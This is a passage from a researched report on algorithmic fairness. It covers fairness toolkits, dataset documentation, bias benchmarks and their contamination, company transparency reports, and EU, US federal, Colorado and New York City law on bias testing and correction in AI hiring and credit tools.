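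*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) examined how people in industry used these two toolkits. The practitioners needed more help fitting the tools to their own setting and discussing the results with colleagues. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), a survey of software practitioners, found that people adopted toolkits mainly when they expected them to be useful and were in the habit of using them. Neither study measured whether the toolkits made products fairer.

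*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) analysed 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used one or more of 13 fairness libraries. These public projects reveal little about the private code that companies run on real applicants.

Developers stop maintaining many toolkits within a few years. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 projects and found that 53% became inactive within three years. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) counted 62 toolkits, of which only 20 were actively maintained. An abandoned toolkit may stop working with newer software, and nobody will correct its errors.

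### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet documents a dataset. According to *Tackling Documentation Debt* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), the best-known template has more than 50 questions, covering why the dataset exists, who is in it, how its creators collected and cleaned the data, and how people should use it. A model card documents a trained model's intended uses and limits and, ideally, its error rates for different groups.

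Good documentation can prevent specific mistakes. For example, a datasheet listing the share of harmless lesions from each source would have alerted a developer to the study whose data made Rolf and colleagues' skin-cancer model worse.

Bad documentation can mislead many researchers. German Credit, a dataset of loans that a bank made in the 1970s, has a column that supposedly records each borrower's sex and marital status. But one of its codes covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced, so nobody can reliably tell borrowers' sex from it. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found that researchers were still using the column years later to compare men and women. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found that 10 of 22 papers using the dataset reported extracting sex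 from it.

The correction was public, so part of the problem was that researchers didn't find it or didn't look for it. To make such information easier to find, Fabris and colleagues wrote short, standardised descriptions of more than 200 datasets, with feedback from 79 curators and other experts.

Companies have to evaluate the quality of their training data before they can document it. According to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, only 24% of companies with an AI strategy have a policy for such evaluations.

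### Shared bias tests

If every vendor designs its own test, a buyer can't tell whether one product is fairer than another or was just given an easier test. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft has made a similar argument about AI risks in general. NIST's face-recognition tests avoid this problem by measuring every submitted algorithm in the same way.

However, once a test is public, developers can train on it. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of sentences, and a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 600 of them. A developer could train the model on those pairs until it prefers the stereotype in 500, a neutral score. Given 1,000 new pairs, it might still prefer the stereotype in nearly 600. Developers can also train on a test by accident, if it is on a website that ends up in the training data.

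NIST reduces this risk by testing algorithms on photographs that it keeps private. But outsiders can't inspect the photographs for gaps or errors, so they have to trust NIST.

Even an accurate score on a bias test may not apply to a different task. Newer models usually do better than older ones on standard tests, but they did worse in Wu and colleagues' hiring game.

### Incident databases and technical standards

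Incident databases collect reports of harm so that developers can learn from other people's failures. Someone planning to sell face recognition to the police could read about earlier wrongful arrests and require officers to find independent evidence before acting on a match.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. The average number of incidents reported in the media rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. People also used AI systems more over this period, and journalists may have paid them more attention, so the rise doesn't show that the systems became more harmful. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, describes a similar gap in what 13 leading AI developers disclose: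 the public knows more than ever about how people use their models, but not how common harms are.

Entries can also be wrong. OECD's *Study Finds Racial Bias in AI Hiring Algorithms*, an AI-generated summary of the pymetrics research, states that more than 25% of black applicants "faced adverse outcomes". But Bommasani and colleagues found that 26% of applications from black applicants went to positions with adverse impact, and many of those applications succeeded. A developer should use such a database to find cases and then read the original sources.

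Technical standards provide agreed definitions and procedures. For example, the international report ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes types of bias in AI systems and ways to measure them. A buyer can refer to a standard in a contract, so that both sides mean the same thing by "bias". How large a gap between groups is acceptable still depends on what the system is for, even when both sides agree on how to measure it.

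### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since 2025 the OECD has published organisations' answers to a questionnaire based on the code. One question is about how the organisation promotes data quality and reduces harmful bias, including in its training data.

OpenAI says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that most of its effective testing and correction happens after pre-training, because filtering the data alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". It also lists some material it filters out, such as hateful content and graphic sexual images.

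Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that, depending on the product, teams "may be required to assess the quantity and suitability of data sets". They may also have to check how inclusive the data are and whether the data represent the intended uses.

Neither answer would help another developer much, because neither explains how to carry out a check, what result would count as a failure or how much any correction helped. A developer could take from OpenAI's answer the suggestion to put more effort into post-training, and from Microsoft's the headings of a checklist. OpenAI's earlier account of DALL·E 2 was far more useful. It disclosed how a filter had removed too many images of women and gave the formula that corrected this, so another developer could look for the same fault and try the same fix.

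Microsoft is more candid about testing, acknowledging that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings". It also reports that an independent body certified two of its Copilot products under a standard for managing AI risks. The certification is evidence that Microsoft has a process for managing those risks, but it doesn't show how often the products make mistakes about any group.

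*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and found similar problems. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and many didn't distinguish between what a company was doing and what it planned to do. The reports rarely included figures such as error rates. They were also hard to compare, because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages and some described particular models while others described the whole company.

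The OECD (2025) gave a more favourable account, in which many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. That account relies on the organisations' own reports, which the OECD does not check before publishing.

The reports may still be useful to the organisations that write them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that answering the questions can help a company find gaps in its policies and decide who is responsible for what. Small companies have more difficulty answering them, because they have fewer staff and often know little about the models they buy from others. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may be unable to answer questions about that model's training data.

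The OECD has since revised the questionnaire to attract a wider range of organisations. It published 31 reports on 2 October 2026, including new ones from OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The same few datasets

Researchers usually show that a correction method works by testing it on public datasets, and they have relied heavily on three of these. Fabris and colleagues counted how many articles on algorithmic fairness used each one between 2014 and mid-2021.

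| Dataset | Articles | What it records | Some of its weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | Americans' incomes in 1994 | The task, predicting who earns over $50,000, has little practical use, and results depend heavily on that cut-off |
| COMPAS | 81 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida | It contains clerical errors and lacks some of the information the real tool used |
| German Credit | 35 | Bank loans from 1973 to 1975 | Borrowers' sex can't be recovered, and people refused a loan are missing |

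Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on Adult, a census dataset. It was a reasonable starting point, but success at predicting 1994 incomes is weak evidence that a method will work on welfare applications today.

These datasets also influence which groups researchers study. Simson and colleagues examined 142 papers that used 36 datasets between them. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but none of the papers used this information to test for unfairness.

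Researchers often remove small groups from their data. The COMPAS dataset has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race, 38 discarded some groups and 20 merged them. Only one kept all six, and it was the only one to treat Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Using fewer groups makes the mathematics easier, since many methods compare only two. But a developer can't learn from the other 58 papers whether a method would help or harm Asian or Native American people.

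### How preparing the data changes the result

Researchers can use the same dataset and still run different tests. Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used records of a Portuguese bank's sales calls to predict which customers would open a savings deposit. The papers prepared the data in seven different ways. Some compared customers by age, others by job or marital status. Even the papers that used age grouped people differently, with one rule putting a 65-year-old in the same group as a 20-year-old and another separating them.

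To see whether the differences between versions mattered, the researchers trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness, measured by differences in error rates between groups. They calculated how well the rankings from different versions agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness. One model was the second fairest on one version and the second-least fair on another.

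Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike. The models also differed less in fairness than in performance, so small random differences could more easily change their fairness ranking. Still, a developer who copies the "fairest" model from a published comparison can't assume it will be fair on their own data. Papers often leave out the details needed to judge this. In half of the 262 prediction experiments that Simson and colleagues checked, the researchers did not fully explain which features they used.

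### Why a method may not transfer

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, applied one method from AIF360 to three datasets. The method changes the training procedure to make selection rates more equal between groups, and the user can set its strength. On Adult, it generally reduced the gaps between men and women. On COMPAS, weak and moderate settings widened the gaps, and stronger ones reduced them only with a large loss of accuracy. On records of 649 Portuguese school pupils, boys and girls had nearly equal selection rates before correction, and the method never improved on this, but it reduced the gap between older and younger pupils.

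A larger comparison also found that no correction method was consistently best. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares them in a consistent, documented way. Combining these datasets with different protected characteristics gave 136 test cases. The researchers ran seven correction methods and an uncorrected model five times on each case, producing 5,440 models. Some methods tended to do well, but corrections often changed a measure by 0.01 or less.

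The results depended partly on how easily the other features revealed a person's group. A method that works by hiding clues to sex, for example, can do little if the data contain few such clues. Differences in base rates also strongly affected some methods, as in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations of reweighting, but hardly affected others.

FairGround makes it easier to find where a method fails, and it includes smaller sets of deliberately varied datasets for researchers who can't test all 44. But nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States. The experiments also reduced each protected characteristic to two groups, because some methods required it. Simson and colleagues had criticised the same weakness in earlier research on COMPAS.

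A developer can use such comparisons to choose two or three promising methods, but then has to test them on the people the system will affect.

### Secrecy and independent access

Most developers of large models are reluctant to disclose their training data because they fear lawsuits and competition, according to BABL AI's *OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training*. Privacy is a better reason for keeping some data secret. The public COMPAS dataset links defendants' race and criminal history to details that easily identify them. But publishing the data also let other researchers check ProPublica's analysis and argue about what it meant.

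An organisation can allow outside scrutiny without publishing everyone's records. Amsterdam's staff ran tests for Lighthouse Reports and returned only the totals, and pymetrics gave its records to researchers who agreed to withhold confidential information. With those records, the researchers could examine each job separately, and they found adverse impact that did not show up in the company's own pooled results.

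Outcome records have limits too. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell from them why some of pymetrics's models had failed in use. A company's own account of its training data, rejected models and earlier tests could help explain such failures, and outsiders can then check that account against the outcome records.

Companies could make their voluntary reports much more useful by including a few figures. For each job, a hiring vendor could publish how many people from each group applied and how many the model recommended. With four groups, that is eight numbers, enough for anyone to calculate the impact ratios and test whether the gaps could be due to chance. The vendor could withhold figures for very small groups to protect privacy. Because a vendor could publish false numbers, an independent auditor would need to check them against the original records.

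Amsterdam and pymetrics both chose to let outsiders examine their systems. Organisations that expect embarrassing results are more likely to refuse, so the systems that outsiders get to examine may be fairer than the rest. Legally required audits could cover some of the systems that organisations would otherwise keep closed.

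## What the law requires and restricts

Few laws require audits of AI systems, and the laws on discrimination now diverge. The European Union will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their training data and reduce it. US federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, the doctrine that gave employers and lenders a legal reason to look for unequal results. The Justice Department also argues that some attempts to even out those results are themselves discriminatory.

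### The European duty to examine training data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest rules on high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 10, whose current wording is set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the data used to develop them. Developers must examine their datasets for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

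Besides addressing missing groups, Article 10 requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The makers of the American health-care algorithm would therefore have had to address their use of spending as a proxy for illness. Developers must also account for the place and setting where people will use the system.

However, Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups. Reweighting Amsterdam's welfare model almost equalised its false positive shares but widened the gap in false discovery rates. A developer in the same position couldn't tell from Article 10 whether this result was enough to comply. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late.

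That delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools. The rules now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A hiring tool already on sale to private employers when the rules start can stay on the market without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly.

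### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The AI Act originally made an exception for correcting bias, but only for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. For example, an employer can now use the exception to check a hiring tool it bought for bias.

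Article 4a allows organisations to use sensitive data to correct bias only when "strictly necessary". EU data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep that limit, according to National Law Review (2026). An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also secure the sensitive data, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

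Two of these safeguards could make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from giving the records to an outside auditor under this exception. The auditor might have to work as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam, by sending tests for the organisation's own staff to run. The duty to delete the data is also a problem, because a model can pass its first test and then become biased in use, as Amsterdam's did. A company that had deleted its data on ethnicity would need to collect them again to detect the bias.

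Article 4a already applies, so developers can prepare before Article 10 takes effect. For systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a permits bias testing but doesn't require it. Sex and age are not specially protected kinds of data, so organisations can use them for testing under ordinary data protection rules.

### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact when enforcing civil rights laws. The order binds the agencies, but it can't repeal a statute, overrule a court, or stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

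The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, then amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and expressly remove disparate impact from the regulation. They also restrict special-purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

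Under this rule, a lender whose model rejects far more black applicants faces no claim under the federal credit statute based on that result alone. Deliberately using a proxy for race remains illegal. Disparate impact is also still grounds for a claim under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, so they may reject the bureau's reading of the credit statute. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) reports that a lawsuit in Washington, DC, seeks to strike down the rule.

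The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, declares unconstitutional the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The opinion's main argument is that nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who are liable for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It argues that the government can't pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise.

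The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way of exposing probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to achieve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar procedures count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The person suing must prove that the particular practice caused the gap.
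- That person must also prove that an alternative would have a less unequal effect and serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

An employer using the invented hiring model with an impact ratio of 0.75 would generally have to validate it under the guidelines. Under the opinion, a plausible connection to the job would be enough, and rejected applicants would have to prove that a fairer model would work just as well, which they would rarely have the data to do.

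This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court established disparate impact. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, and the Supreme Court held that the lack of intent did not excuse it. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts support its argument, but the Court did not base its decision on them, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

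The Justice Department's opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), although employers can use its arguments in court. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, because a different statute covers that.

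The federal retreat still matters for people who can sue on their own, because without a federal investigation they may never learn that they have a case. A rejected applicant sees only their own result, while a federal investigator could demand the selection rates for everyone who applied.

### Colorado's change of approach

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring organisations that use AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). In May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower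 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law.

The new law covers systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. Organisations must tell people that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable". For example, a rejected applicant could correct a wrong employment date but could not demand a correction to the model's score.

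The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the system's output. These requirements are a sensible response to the experiments in which people adopted an AI's bias, but they may be hard to enforce, because a reviewer who always agrees with the system may be deferring to it or may have reached the same conclusions independently.

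The new law does not require anyone to test a model for bias or correct its data. Developers must tell their customers about the categories of training data and any known risks, so a developer who never tests for bias will have less to disclose. Hospitals in Colorado are exempt from most of these duties, so the law largely does not cover tools like the algorithm that underrated black patients' needs.

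Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would take 40% of one full-time employee's time. That is very little for a whole state, even though the law will apply for only half of that year.

Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and they are a stronger reason to test for bias. If a biased system leads to unlawful discrimination, a court can divide the blame between the developer and the organisation that used it. The developer generally can't use a contract to make the customer pay its share.

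### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closer to requiring the figures that would let outsiders check a hiring tool. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also publish the impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

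The law doesn't require a tool to pass its audit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the same model, although the figure might help someone sue under another law. Audits also don't have to cover age or disability, even though older and disabled applicants tend to fare worst when language models judge résumés.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with a poor audit result has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

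Enforcement has been weak too. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is unsurprising when many applicants don't know that software screened them.

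### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring concerns who is responsible when a vendor's software screens people for many employers. Derek Mobley, who is black, is over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports that much of Workday's defence is that it supplies software and does not do the hiring.

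In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring authority to the software, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). If that theory succeeds at trial, a vendor could be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring.

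In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other rejected applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday then argued that federal age law protects existing employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view, HR Dive reports, but Lin rejected it and let the claim go ahead in March 2026.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants. In the latest ruling on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page, reported on 6 July, the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal the decision on age.

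These rulings only allow the case to continue, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't address the age claim, which is the furthest advanced, but Workday could use the opinion's arguments against the race claims.

### When correcting data becomes disparate treatment

In the earlier reweighting example, a hired woman's record counted twice as much as a hired man's. A man rejected by the resulting model could argue that the employer disadvantaged him because of his sex. No American court appears to have ruled on this argument.

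Whether a de-biasing method is legal likely depends on where race or sex enters the process. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs based on race or sex. This would rule out using Feldman and colleagues' repair on applicants' test scores. It is less clear whether the law permits the other methods.

| Correction | Where race or sex enters | Likely position under Title VII |
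|---|---|---|
| Replacing a faulty label for everyone | Measuring the original gap | Easiest to defend |
| Collecting more examples from a group | Choosing whose data to collect | Usually defensible if it makes the model more accurate |
| Choosing the model with the smallest gap | Comparing finished models | Disputed |
| Reweighting or relabelling | Changing individual training records | Disputed, and riskier |
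| Adjusting applicants' test scores or cut-offs | Each decision | Forbidden |

The main precedent for treating such corrections as discrimination is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

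The Office of Legal Counsel takes the principle further, arguing that even a step that doesn't mention race is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Pymetrics's models didn't use race, but the company chose them partly by comparing selection rates across races. On the Office's view, a white applicant who lost a recommendation as a result might have a claim.

Defenders of such corrections can reply that *Ricci* concerned people who had already taken a test and earned their results, while nobody is entitled to a particular model before an employer has chosen one. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Training a model looks more like designing a test than throwing out its results, and the finished model can apply the same rule to everyone.

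The Office's broader principle also has limited support. The authorities it cites include *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting rights, and a dissent from the Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy. The policy did not use applicants' race, but critics said the school had adopted it to change its racial mix. An appeals court had upheld the policy, and the Supreme Court's refusal left that ruling in place without setting a national precedent.

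The Office's own limits on disparate impact create another difficulty. The Office says that an employer's refusal to use an equally effective alternative with a less unequal effect can be evidence of discrimination. Employers must therefore be free to adopt such alternatives, which they can identify only by comparing results across groups. This supports choosing the fairer of two equally good models. It gives less support to corrections that make predictions worse, or to adjusting a model until it meets a fixed racial target, which looks more like a quota.

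Reweighting is easiest to justify when the labels are wrong, because it then removes an advantage that men should not have had. An employer can't tell from hiring records alone whether the labels are wrong, so it would need independent evidence, such as a blind reassessment of past applicants, to persuade a court that the correction was justified.

A vendor that sells the same hiring model in Paris and Dallas is subject to both sets of rules. From December 2027, it will have to record under European law the biases it found and what it did about them. In Texas, a rejected applicant's lawyer could try to use that record as proof that the vendor took race or sex into account. European law also limits how bias can be corrected. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer could not automatically prefer women over equally qualified men. Article 4a allows organisations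 to use sensitive data, but a correction based on that data may still be unlawful.

In the United States, developers have more legal freedom to correct training data for disability and age than for race and sex. Federal disability law does not let people without disabilities bring claims that an employer favoured disabled people. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that federal age discrimination law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones.
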